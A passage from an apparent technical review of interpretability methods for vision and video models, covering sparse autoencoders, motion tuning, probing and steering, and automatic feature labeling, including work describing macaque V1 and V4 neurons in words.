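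A low automated score can also mean that the captions left out what mattered, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that responds to a particular curve will look uninterpretable if the captions only mention "brown feathers". The dictionaries were also unusually dense, with about half of all entries active at a time in the ReLU SAEs and about a fifth in the TopK SAEs. Klotz and colleagues, by comparison, mostly allowed 32 active entries in dictionaries of up to 4,096. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from dictionaries that were barely sparse. Even so, choosing a dictionary for its reconstruction or sparsity doesn't guarantee that its features will be easier to understand.

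### From a dictionary entry to a description

Dictionaries often give better candidates for interpretation than single units, especially where units are polysemantic. But a dictionary entry is only a direction in activation space, so researchers still have to find its label, tuning curve and invariances by experiment. They can use the methods developed for neurons and units.

Kim and colleagues' dictionary for the second layer of a transformer contained features that appeared to detect curves. They measured these features' tuning curves, as the OpenAI team had done for InceptionV1. Each feature responded to a particular angle, and together the features covered the full circle. Mohan and colleagues similarly used gratings to test features selective for orientation.

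Another feature, in the first layer, responds to L-shaped corners that fit within a single patch of the transformer's grid, but not to the same corners split between patches. "Corner detector" would therefore be an unfaithful label, and exemplars alone might not reveal the problem because they show only corners that fit.

Exemplars are almost no help in interpreting some features. Kim and colleagues found features that activate in a particular row, column or patch of the image, regardless of the content there. The strongest exemplars of such a feature may have no visible content in common. This dependence on position became clear only when the researchers averaged each feature's activation at every position over many images.

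## How are features characterized in video models, where time matters?

Motion features are even harder to describe with a picture or a noun. Suppose a ball moves from left to right across three frames. The reversed clip contains the same three frames, so no single frame can show whether a unit responds more to rightward or leftward motion, and the noun "ball" fits both clips. A still image also leaves out speed and the order of events.

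*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* searched for still images that a model built on V-JEPA 2 predicts will excite the motion area MT. The resulting images contained radial streaks, converging lines and elongated shapes, which look like frozen motion. Photographs of speeding cars also activate MT in people, so the images may accurately reflect how the model responds to stills. But the paper acknowledges that these images cannot distinguish tuning for real motion from tuning for the visual traces that suggest it.

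Exemplar clips contain motion along with everything else in the scene. If the ten clips that most activate a unit all show someone rolling a ball across a lawn, the unit may respond to the rolling, the ball, the arm or the grass. People tend to film the same action in similar places, so adding more exemplars may not help distinguish these possibilities.

### Shuffled frames and restyled clips

In *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) separated motion from scene by altering one and keeping the other. They call information static if it is available in a single frame and dynamic if it requires several. For each clip, they made static pairs, which have the same frames in different orders, and dynamic pairs, which have the same movement but different artistic styles. The styles change the colours, brightness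 and textures.

One study averaged each unit's activation over the whole clip and correlated the averages across many pairs of clips. A unit counts as dynamic if the correlation is above 0.5 for restyled pairs and below 0.5 for shuffled pairs. It counts as static if the reverse is true, and as joint if both correlations are above 0.5.

In most of the action-recognition networks the researchers tested, nearly all units in the last layer were static or joint. The main exceptions were networks, or branches of networks, that receive many frames in quick succession. Training data also mattered. One network had no dynamic units when trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of everyday human actions, but had some when trained on Something-Something v2 (SSv2). In SSv2, people handle objects, and the classes include moving something from left to right and from right to left.

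The joint units are hard to interpret. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that restyling leaves outlines largely intact, so a unit that responds to the outline of a hand could pass both tests without being sensitive to movement. Static cues can also remain in data that researchers chose for its motion. Networks trained on shuffled frames kept much of their accuracy on Diving48, even though some of its dives differ by only one rotation, but lost more on SSv2.

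### Synthesizing a unit's preferred clip

Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018), in *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, extended feature visualization to time. Their network has two inputs: a colour image, and a series of optical-flow maps that record how far and in which direction each point moves between frames. The search changes both inputs, and its smoothness penalty also covers change over time:

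R = Σ [κ(Dₕ² + Dᵥ²) + χDₜ²]

Dₕ and Dᵥ are the differences between horizontally and vertically neighbouring points, and Dₜ is the difference between one moment and the next. A large χ favours slow change, and χ = 0 leaves change over time unrestricted.

For one unit, the colour image showed coloured blobs. With a penalty on change over time, the flow maps showed round objects moving in straight lines, like billiard balls. Without the penalty (χ = 0), they showed motion bursting outwards in several directions, as when the cue ball hits the others. The colour image changed too, although its own penalty had stayed the same. As with the penalty for still images, the experimenter's choice of χ therefore affects the label, in this case whether the unit appears to respond to rolling balls or to collisions. The inputs generated with and without the penalty both activate the unit strongly, so seeing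 both is more informative than seeing only one.

In earlier layers, changing χ altered the speed of a unit's preferred motion but not its direction. Feichtenhofer and colleagues concluded that these units are invariant to speed. The pictures suggest this, but a tuning curve measured at controlled speeds would show how far the invariance extends.

Their most useful result was an unexpected confound in a network that distinguished applying lipstick from applying eye makeup with more than 90 percent accuracy. The visualization of the lipstick unit included moving eyes, presumably because people in the dataset keep their eyes still while someone applies eye makeup. Testing the network on lipstick clips in which the eyes don't move could show whether it relies on this cue. *Leaping Into Memories* (2023) later synthesized clips for transformers as well as convolutional networks, with a term that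 keeps motion coherent from frame to frame.

### Tracing a feature through a clip

Another approach marks where a feature occurs in real clips, and when. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, did this in three steps:

1. Divide each clip's activations into tubelets, connected regions of space and time within which the activations are similar.
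2. Average the activations in each tubelet and group similar tubelets from different clips. Each group is a "concept".
3. Mask a large random set of concepts, measure how much the model's performance falls, and repeat this thousands of times. A concept's importance depends on the average fall when it is in the masked set.

Masking one concept at a time had little effect because transformers are redundant enough that other parts of the network can make up for the loss.

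In a VideoMAE model trained to recognize actions, the most important concept the method identified for the class "dropping something into something" covered the object until it fell, then both the object and its container. No single frame could show this change. The concept also suggests how the model might distinguish dropping something into a box from dropping it behind one.

Rendered videos made it possible to check the concepts against each object's true outline, which the renderer records. In TCOW, a model that tracks objects even when something hides them, the best-matching concepts overlapped with the true outlines of containers by 74 percent. Concepts built from random crops reached 43 percent, and TCOW's own output, which it had learned from labeled outlines, reached 78 percent. For the tracked object, the concepts reached 19 percent, compared with 37 percent for TCOW's output.

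A tubelet shows where a feature is active but not what activates it. A concept that follows a hand could depend on the hand's shape or its movement, and telling which would require testing it on clips with shuffled frames. The method also favours compact regions, so it has trouble with concepts spread across the picture, as Kowal and colleagues acknowledge. A camera pan is one example, since it moves the whole picture at once.

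### Rolling balls with known speed and direction

Rendered clips also let an experimenter change the motion while keeping the scene fixed. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) rendered a ball rolling in a straight line across a flat floor, seen from above. They made 392 clips of 16 frames each, using eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points for each combination of direction and speed. In a second set, the ball started at rest and accelerated. They ran the clips through three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest version of VideoMAE-v2, VideoMAE's successor, and trained linear probes on each layer.

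Their main probes received a layer's activations averaged over all positions and times. The averaging matters because a probe given the frames in order can compute the motion itself. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports that linear probes identified an object's direction of motion with 97.4 percent accuracy from SigLIP, an image model trained with captions, and 98.8 percent from V-JEPA. SigLIP processes each frame separately, so the probe likely compared the object's position in successive frames. Accuracy differed more on whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards, with 65.3 percent for SigLIP and 80.8 percent for V-JEPA.

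From the averaged activations, Joseph and colleagues could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration in the earliest layers. They could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network, around layer 8 of 24 in V-JEPA 2 Large. At about the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys, a set of rendered clips in which objects may vanish, change shape or jump along their path. They call this depth the "Physics Emergence Zone".

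Earlier layers contain some information about direction, but it is tied to particular locations. In layers before the zone, a probe trained on one half of the picture did poorly on the other half. Its accuracy rose sharply at the zone, and from there on a single patch was enough to read the direction. Joseph and colleagues compare this change with the step from V1, where motion signals are local, to MT, where neurons combine them over larger areas.

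The ball's position is a possible confound. At the highest speed, a ball rolls about 4.7 metres during a clip, while the starting points span only 4 metres, so a ball that rolls right tends to spend the clip further to the right. A probe could use this without any information about motion. However, probes that detect whether a clip's frames are in the correct order began to succeed at about the same depth, and position alone would not reveal the order. Joseph and colleagues found a similar pattern in clips with several objects, but the probes there were much weaker, explaining at most about a third of the variance in any object's velocity.

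### Direction tuning like that in MT

For each unit in the layers between attention steps, Joseph and colleagues fitted a tuning curve for the ball's direction θ:

y = β₀ + β_c cos θ + β_s sin θ

The unit's preferred direction is the angle whose cosine and sine are in the ratio β_c to β_s. If both are 3, for example, it is 45 degrees. In the zone, most units fitted the curve well, and together their preferred directions covered all 360 degrees, like those of the direction-selective neurons in MT. In the first layer, the tuning was sparse and disorganized.

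This equation allows only one peak and gives every curve the same width. A unit that responds equally to leftward and rightward motion would have β_c and β_s near zero, so it would look untuned even if it did not respond to vertical motion at all. The result is therefore good evidence of which directions the units prefer, but not of how narrowly they are tuned.

*Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) counts units whose activations are significantly related to speed, horizontal or vertical velocity, acceleration or direction. Layer 11 of a V-JEPA 2 model had 856 such units out of 1,024, and the final layer had 294. VideoMAE had 540 out of 768 in its final layer. DINOv2, which processes one image at a time, had none. The lower count in V-JEPA 2's final layer is consistent with Joseph and colleagues' finding that motion information peaks in the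 middle layers.

But only 21 of the 1,024 units in layer 11 passed the test for direction itself. The two studies examined different parts of the network, and a test that strictly limits false positives will miss some weakly tuned units. Even so, the number of "direction units" in a model depends heavily on the definition.

### How many axes does motion direction need?

Joseph and colleagues also asked how many axes (directions in activation space) carry information about the ball's direction. They trained a probe, removed the axes it used from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. Each probe predicts the sine and cosine of the angle, so it uses two axes. They had to remove about 40 to 50 axes in the zone, and up to 80 near the output, before the probes failed. The number depends on the details of the procedure, and their comparison of direction with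 physical plausibility uses 136 axes for layer 8.

A large count does not necessarily mean the model has dozens of separate direction features. Suppose one unit's activation is z + n, where z is 1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward, and n is unrelated noise that is also 1 or −1. A second unit's activation is just n. Subtracting the second from the first gives z exactly, so the first probe uses the axis (1, −1). Removing that axis leaves the sum of the two units, z + 2n, which a second probe can use because it still explains 20 percent of the variance in z. The procedure therefore counts two axes, although the direction of motion affects only the first unit.

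Joseph and colleagues steered the model to test whether the axes could control its representation. They took clips of balls rolling in all eight directions and changed layer 8's activations so that the probes would read a single target angle. Changing the activations along only one probe's axes gave an average error above 80 degrees, close to the 90 expected by chance, while changing them along all the axes brought the error below 0.5 degrees.

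The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because they calculated the new activations to make those probes give the target angle. A fairer test used a new probe trained on other clips. Its error fell from 82.9 degrees without steering to 11.9 degrees after steering with 20 probes, but stayed above 50 degrees with only one to five. This is good evidence that information about direction is spread over many axes. But the test measured only a probe's output, so it doesn't show that steering would make V-JEPA 2 predict a different path for the ball.

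### Blocking attention to nearby patches

In the zone, Joseph and colleagues found attention heads that mostly combine information from patches close together in space and time. They tested whether this local attention matters by blocking it in those layers. V-JEPA 2 represents each clip as eight time steps of 14 by 14 patches, and they blocked attention within a chosen number of patches, time steps or both:

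| Attention blocked within | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| 13 patches and 6 time steps | Below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

R² is the share of the variance that the probe explains. Guessing whether an event is possible would be right about half the time.

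The fourth row is the strongest evidence. Blocking three patches alone left the R² for direction at 0.95, and blocking one time step alone left it at 0.94, but blocking both reduced it to 0.14. Either kind of nearby attention seems able to make up for the loss of the other. Accuracy on ImageNet's still photographs barely changed, so this mask did little general damage to the network. The largest mask did much more.

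The table also shows that the two abilities depend on attention differently. Blocking three time steps reduced accuracy at judging whether events are possible almost to chance, but left direction fairly easy to read. Joseph and colleagues found that the axes for the two tasks overlapped no more than randomly chosen ones would. They conclude that the model does not reuse its estimate of an object's direction to judge whether an event is possible, as a physics simulator might.

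### Can one axis control a physical judgement?

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that a single axis is enough to steer VideoMAE's judgement of whether an event is possible. This does not necessarily contradict Joseph and colleagues, because Alam did not steer the direction of motion and used a small model with 12 layers.

Alam trained a probe on layer 5 to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips, then added a multiple α of the probe's weight vector w, scaled to length 1, to every patch. With α = 5, the probe classified every test clip as impossible, and with α = −5 it classified every clip as possible. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the same probe did the judging. Its score for activations x is w·x plus a constant, and after the change it is

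w·(x + αw/‖w‖) = w·x + α‖w‖

so a large enough α always changes the answer, whether or not VideoMAE uses that axis for anything.

Alam also added the vector at each of the other layers in turn. It changed the probe's outputs when added at layers 0 to 5 but not at layers 6 to 11, and Alam took this as evidence that the physics representation is localized. But adding the vector at layer 6 or later cannot affect a probe that reads layer 5, because the network computes layer 5 first. The results for layers 0 to 4 are more informative, since the vector's effect had to persist through the layers in between.

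Alam had to remove only two or three axes before the probes fell to chance, while Joseph and colleagues had to remove about 20 for the same kind of judgement. But Alam's first probe was only 70.1 percent accurate, so it started closer to chance. Alam also found no sudden emergence, since accuracy was already 69.8 percent at layer 0. This fits Joseph and colleagues' finding that smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 did not show it reliably. The studies are therefore compatible, but only Joseph and colleagues checked their steering with a probe that was not used for the steering itself.

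Both studies rely on IntPhys, and the physics signal they report may not generalize far beyond that dataset. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) trained probes on IntPhys 2, which has more varied scenes and more complex violations, and the probes performed near chance in every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. A linear probe might miss information that a more complex one would find, but the simplest reading is that the earlier probes picked up something specific to the first dataset, in which case "physically impossible" would be an inaccurate label for the axis they found.

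Musa and colleagues had much more success with camera motion. Their probes detected pans, tilts, zooms and other movements with average scores above 90, where guessing would score 50. They also plotted the activations for successive moments of a clip, which often followed a smooth curve. This suggests that steering along a straight line could produce activations that no real clip would. Steering along a fitted curve stayed closer to the clip's real activations, but they had fitted the curve to those same activations, which favored it in the comparison.

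### Sparse dictionaries that flicker

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also weaken continuity between video frames. A feature that follows an object should usually stay active from one frame to the next. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 and VideoMAE activations for 10,000 SSv2 clips. Each dictionary had 6,144 entries, with 64 active at a time. They measured coherence as the correlation between a feature's activation in one frame and the next. For DINOv2, coherence fell 36 percent, from 0.435 in the original activations to 0.277 in the SAE's features.

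The TopK step explains much of the fall. Suppose only one entry can be active, and two entries score 5.0 and 4.9 in one frame, then 4.9 and 5.0 in the next. The scores have hardly changed, but the SAE's output goes from (5.0, 0) to (0, 5.0). A person watching either feature would see it switch on or off for no visible reason.

Dokme and Vishwanath added a contrastive loss to the training:

L = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

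Here s₊ is the similarity between the SAE's features for a patch and for the same position in the next frame. The sum runs over that match and all the other patches in the comparison, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when the matching patches have similar features and the others do not. The researchers also tried a Matryoshka version, in which a fifth of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations by itself. For DINOv2, the results were:

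| Representation | Variance explained | Coherence | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| With contrastive loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive Matryoshka, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

Action accuracy is how often a linear probe identified the action in a clip. The last dictionary is more coherent than the original activations, but it explains much less of their variance than the standard SAE does. Smoothing the standard SAE's features over time barely improved coherence and cut action accuracy to about 7 percent.

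Features that are more coherent over time are not always more faithful to the video. A feature for the moment when a ball hits the floor should be active only briefly, but the contrastive loss discourages that. The loss also compares the same position in successive frames, so when a ball rolls out of a patch, the loss encourages similar features for the ball and the empty floor. Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge that camera movement weakens their assumption that objects stay in place. DINOv2 also processes each frame separately, so its dictionary can only contain features of still images, even if those features persist across frames.

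To test what the action probe relied on, they set its most heavily weighted features to zero. Removing ten features from the contrastive SAE cut accuracy from 20.2 to 10.9 percent, while removing ten random ones had no such effect. But removing the top 100 left accuracy at 16.1 percent, higher than after removing ten, so the drop in accuracy is a poor guide to how much each feature matters. In another control, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. Action accuracy was 19.6 percent, compared with 19.7 percent for a trained decoder, so Korznikov and colleagues' warning about partly random dictionaries applies to video too.

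### A gap that depended on the measure

Dokme and Vishwanath also scored how monosemantic (the opposite of polysemantic) the features were. Like Klindt and colleagues, they averaged the similarity between a feature's exemplars, but gave more weight to stronger activations. When similarity was measured with the same model that supplied the activations, as is usual, VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.36. These scores would suggest that a model trained on video has much more monosemantic features.

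But some models produce higher similarity scores than others for all clips. If a model gives almost any two clips a similarity of 0.95, even a feature that responds at random will score about 0.95. Dokme and Vishwanath measured the similarity of the same clips with CLIP instead, and both models scored about 0.68. The original gap came largely from how each model measures similarity, so scores of this kind cannot be used to compare models.

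All 12 dictionaries scored between 0.66 and 0.69 under CLIP, so this measure hardly distinguished them. These similar scores don't establish that the features are equally clean. Because CLIP was trained on still images, it may represent a hand pushing a cup to the left in nearly the same way as a hand pushing it to the right. A feature that responded to both could then score as well as one that responded to only one.

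## Can features be labeled automatically when the model has no language?

Dokme and Vishwanath's video dictionaries had 6,144 entries each, too many for people to study one at a time. Automatic labeling methods produce a short description of every unit or feature. A model trained only on pixels, such as DINOv3, does not learn words, so the words in its labels have to come from people who annotated pictures or from a second model that learned from text, and either source limits what a label can express.

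### Words from annotated pictures

Perhaps the first such method was Network Dissection. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several collections of pictures with annotations, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then compared the marked area M with the area L that showed a given concept:

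IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The sums run over the pictures. If M covers 100 pixels, L covers 300 and they share 40, the score is 40/360, or 0.11. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8 percent of their pixels. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of labeled units but not the ranking of networks.

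The method needs only a unit's activations, so it works on models trained without labels. Bau and colleagues used it on versions of AlexNet trained to colour photographs, solve puzzles or order video frames.

The method is limited by its fixed list of concepts. Bau and colleagues asked people whether each label described most of a unit's 15 strongest exemplars, counting only units that people could describe consistently. People accepted the labels for 71 percent of these units in AlexNet's fifth layer but only 37 percent in the first, where the list had too few words for colours and textures. They accepted descriptions written by other people for 91 percent and 82 percent, respectively. If nobody annotated the right concept, the method can assign a related one, as when it labeled a unit "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

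Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free text. They showed people the exemplars of about 20,000 units, with the active regions highlighted, and collected three descriptions of each unit. The units came from seven networks, including DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. A captioning network learned from these descriptions, and the resulting method, MILAN, picks the description d with the highest value of

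log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would write d for the exemplars E, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write it for any unit. The second term favours specific descriptions. One AlexNet unit responds to text on screens, but people described its exemplars as "text". Suppose "text" has a probability of 0.02 for these exemplars and 0.01 for units in general, while "text on screens" has 0.012 and 0.0001. An ordinary captioner would choose "text". With λ at 0.2, the value Hernandez and colleagues used, "text" scores −2.99 and "text on screens" scores −2.58, so MILAN chooses the more specific description.

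MILAN's labels agreed with people's descriptions better than Network Dissection's did, even for networks outside MILAN's training data. But it made mistakes on unfamiliar things, such as labeling brass instruments "noodle dishes", and its label for a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Agreement with people also doesn't guarantee that a label is correct, because the people saw only exemplars, which could have misled them.

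### Words from models that learned from captions

CLIP can match pictures to phrases without any new annotation. In CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method by Oikarinen and Weng, a researcher runs the same photographs through the network under study and through CLIP. CLIP scores each photograph against a long list of phrases, and each unit's label is the phrase that best fits the photographs that activate it. The network can be a pixels-only model, because CLIP processes the photographs, not the unit. But even a very long list of phrases can't separate features that CLIP represents the same way.

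*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, a method that generates labels instead of choosing them from a list. One model captions the image regions that activate a unit, and a language model condenses the captions into candidate labels. A third model generates images from the candidates to help choose among them. People picked the method's label as the best more than twice as often as they picked the label from the strongest competing method.

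A fluent label can be less accurate than a weighted sum of concepts. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations describe a unit with such a sum, for example 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared labeling methods on two vision models and found that these sums matched activations across all images better than the other methods' labels, including those from recent language models. The weights probably help because they can describe a unit that responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another.

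The choice of exemplars also affects the label. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 images that did and did not activate a feature and asked for a description. They scored each description by how well GPT-4.1 could use it to tell which new images activated the feature, with guessing scoring about 50. For DINOv3 features in satellite images, labels based on the most extreme exemplars scored 65.0, while labels based on a random sample from the upper half of the activations scored 71.2.

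Meissen and colleagues think that the strongest exemplars are often outliers. In a model for tissue slides, a feature for pale staining may activate most on slides with no tissue. Using the strongest exemplars did much less harm with computer-generated faces, which contain few outliers.

They also tried to isolate features by generating pairs of images that differed only in the feature. This improved the labels slightly for faces, where a generator can remove a pair of glasses without changing anything else. It made the labels worse for satellite images, perhaps because it is unclear what an image of open water should show without the water. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also uses contrasting examples, to label units in ResNets and sparse-autoencoder features in CLIP.

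### Revising a label after an experiment

The methods so far propose a label mainly from a fixed set of images. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes and tests new concepts in a loop. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five of which activate the unit strongly. A language model suggests a new concept based on the names and their scores. An image generator then makes five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also suggests a broader concept that covers the three with the highest scores. For one unit, the first label was "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated the unit more, and the broader concept was "physical exercise".

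Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 units of DINOv3. A picture generated from LINE's label activated the unit more than a control image did about 94 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for CLIP-Dissect. However, this test favours LINE, which searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the unit. They also used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to score how well each photograph matched the label. These scores had a correlation of only about 0.03 with the unit's activation. SigLIP's scores are imperfect, and a rare concept can't explain much of the variation across ordinary photographs. Even so, a label can name something that activates a unit and still predict almost nothing about the unit's activation on most images.

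*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent built from GPT-4V, an early model that could read both text and images. MAIA chooses its own experiments, writing short programs that collect exemplars, generate pictures, edit them and record a unit's activations. If a unit seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can compare the unit's activations for a bow tie on a pet and a bow tie on a child. It can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe an image without the earlier hypotheses in its context.

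Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units each from a ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP. Its descriptions predicted activations on new images better than MILAN's in all three models, and often about as well as those of human experts with the same tools. But MAIA needed human guidance, because it tended to look for evidence that confirmed its first hypothesis and to draw conclusions from too few images. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, though giving an agent more tools doesn't by itself make it test alternative hypotheses.

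### Steering a feature inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model contains an image encoder and a language model trained to process the encoder's output. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used this connection to label features without exemplars. They fed a plain white image to the encoder, added a multiple of one sparse-autoencoder feature's direction at every position, and prompted the language model to describe the image.

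This method cannot be used on a pixels-only model by itself, because no language model has been trained to take its activations as input. A researcher could connect DINOv3 to a language model by training on captioned images, but the labels would then depend partly on what the connection had learned. The other methods need only images and activations, so they can be used on DINOv3.

Steering shows how a feature's direction affects the language model's output, which may not match what activates the feature. For features in Gemma 3's encoder, Ferrando and colleagues generated pictures from each label and checked how often they activated the feature more than a random photograph did. The rate was about 68 percent for labels from steering, 79 percent for labels based on exemplars with heatmaps of the active regions, and 84 percent when they steered the encoder while showing it the exemplars. Steering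 with random directions did much worse than steering with real features, so the added direction did affect the answers. Larger language models also gave better labels.

Steering helped most when the context in a feature's exemplars was misleading. For example, the exemplars for a twig feature may all show a bird on a branch, so a model labels the feature "bird". Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features of another encoder, InternVL3's, for which the two methods' labels differed most in how well they matched the active regions. In 125 of these, the exemplar method with heatmaps named an animal where steering named a background. When they blacked out the inactive parts of the exemplars instead of using heatmaps, the number fell to 19. Masking therefore removes most of this error, and it also works on a pixels-only model.

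### From a monkey's neuron to a sentence and back

A monkey's visual neurons have no words attached either. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, labeled 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, using digital twins to stand in for the neurons. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and keep the 15 with the highest predicted response. If the neuron has a raised baseline, also keep the 15 with the lowest.
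2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro caption each photograph in enough detail for someone to recreate it.
3. Give Gemini the 15 captions and ask for a short description of what they share, including what can vary without changing the response.
4. Have Gemini write several prompts from the description, and have Imagen 4.0, an image generator, turn them into new images.
5. Shift, rotate and resize each new image to find the strongest predicted response, or the weakest for a description of what suppresses the neuron.

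For one V4 neuron, the description was of a high-contrast, eye-like feature, and the new images showed round, glossy forms with bright highlights. Lad and colleagues counted a description as successful if its best image fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the neuron's predicted responses to photographs. As a control, they shifted, rotated and resized random photographs in the same way.

| Area and description | Extreme 5%: from descriptions | Extreme 5%: random photographs | Extreme 1%: from descriptions |
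|---|---|---|---|
| V1, activating | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% |
| V4, activating | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% |

The percentages are shares of neurons. The gap between the descriptions and the random photographs is large, so the words contained information about what the neurons prefer. The V4 result is more interesting because no simple equation covers the whole area. Pasupathy and Connor's curvature model applies to boundary shape, while these descriptions combined shape, colour and texture.

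The test is easier to pass than it seems from the percentages. The top 5 percent of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 images, but the description came from the top 15. As Lad and colleagues acknowledge, an image can therefore pass with a much weaker response than those 15 evoke. A description can also pass with unnecessary details. If a neuron needs only a dark spot with a highlight, "a glossy eye surrounded by skin" will still produce images that excite it. The control used random photographs, not images made from other neurons' descriptions, so the figures don't measure how specific each description is to its neuron.

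Every response in the table is a twin's prediction, because the monkeys never saw the new images. Lad and colleagues kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, which were 84 percent of those recorded in V1 and 52 percent in V4. Similar twins have passed tests in animals, though not perfectly. For instance, Ding and colleagues' image variants excited mouse neurons less than the twin had predicted.

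The models may also agree with one another more than with the brain. The photographs came from ImageNet, the V4 twin uses a ResNet-50 trained on similar images, and Gemini and Imagen probably learned from many such pictures. Lad and colleagues reply that the random photographs went through the same twin and rarely passed. This is good evidence that shared biases don't explain the whole result, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions would hold for drawings, scientific images or anything else unlike ImageNet.

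### What do the words leave out?

Lad and colleagues found no new kind of tuning. The V1 descriptions mention edges, their orientation and the fineness of stripes, and the V4 descriptions mention curves, textures and colours, all of which earlier experiments had found. Lad and colleagues treat the V1 result as a check that the procedure can recover known properties without being told about them. But they asked Gemini for spatial properties such as orientation and scale, so it had a hint about which properties to look for.

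The search in the fifth step also partly makes up for imprecise descriptions. Gemini was poor at stating where a feature should appear and at what size and angle, and the search supplied these afterwards. The preferred angle is much of what characterizes a V1 neuron. The search raised responses less in V1 than in V4, so it does not account for the V1 result, but a description could still pass with the wrong angle.

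Verbal descriptions failed most clearly for suppression in V1. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different patterns may suppress a V1 neuron, so that one description misses most of them. Alternatively, language may be too coarse for exact angles and stripe widths, or the image generator may not draw them accurately. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. However, imprecise language or images would also impair descriptions of what activates a neuron, and those descriptions succeeded in V1. Lad and colleagues even argue that imprecision should impair activating descriptions more, because a much narrower range of images excites a neuron than suppresses it. Their result was the opposite, so imprecise words or images are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

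A comparison of whole groups of neurons gives a better idea of where information disappears. Lad and colleagues measured how similar each pair of neurons was in its responses to exemplars. They then measured the pair's similarity in other ways, for example by comparing the captions of the two neurons' exemplars. If the captions preserve what distinguishes the neurons, pairs that are similar on one measure should be similar on the other. The correlations with the neural measure were:

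| What was compared | V1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar photographs | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Full captions | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Short descriptions | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| New images made from the descriptions | 0.34 | 0.43 |

In V1, the largest drop comes between the full captions and the short descriptions. The captions were already in words, so much of that loss comes from summarizing rather than from using language. In V4, the largest drop comes earlier, when Gemini turns the photographs into captions.

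The last row is surprising because the new images match the neural measure better than the descriptions they were generated from. The image generator had no access to the neurons, so it could use only the text and what it had learned in general about how things look. Part of the apparent loss in the third row must therefore come from the small language model that converted the descriptions into numbers for comparison.

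These results support the view that words are good at identifying a region of possible images, especially when the feature combines things that people already name, but less good at specifying a position within that region. "A sharp point at the bottom left" is a fair description of Pasupathy and Connor's V4 cell, but it doesn't give the exact preferred angle or how quickly the response falls as the point moves away from that angle. A sentence could include these numbers, but with enough of them it would be an equation written in words.

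Some features are hard to label even roughly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a unit whose least activating images make it obvious that it is not a corn detector. A viewer can easily tell which new image belongs with the unit's exemplars, but struggles to say what pattern they share. There might just be no word for the pattern yet. The phrase "high-low frequency detector" was not familiar either until researchers found and described such units. But an automatic method that draws on existing captions is poorly suited to coining a new term.

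### Equations and clusters instead of words

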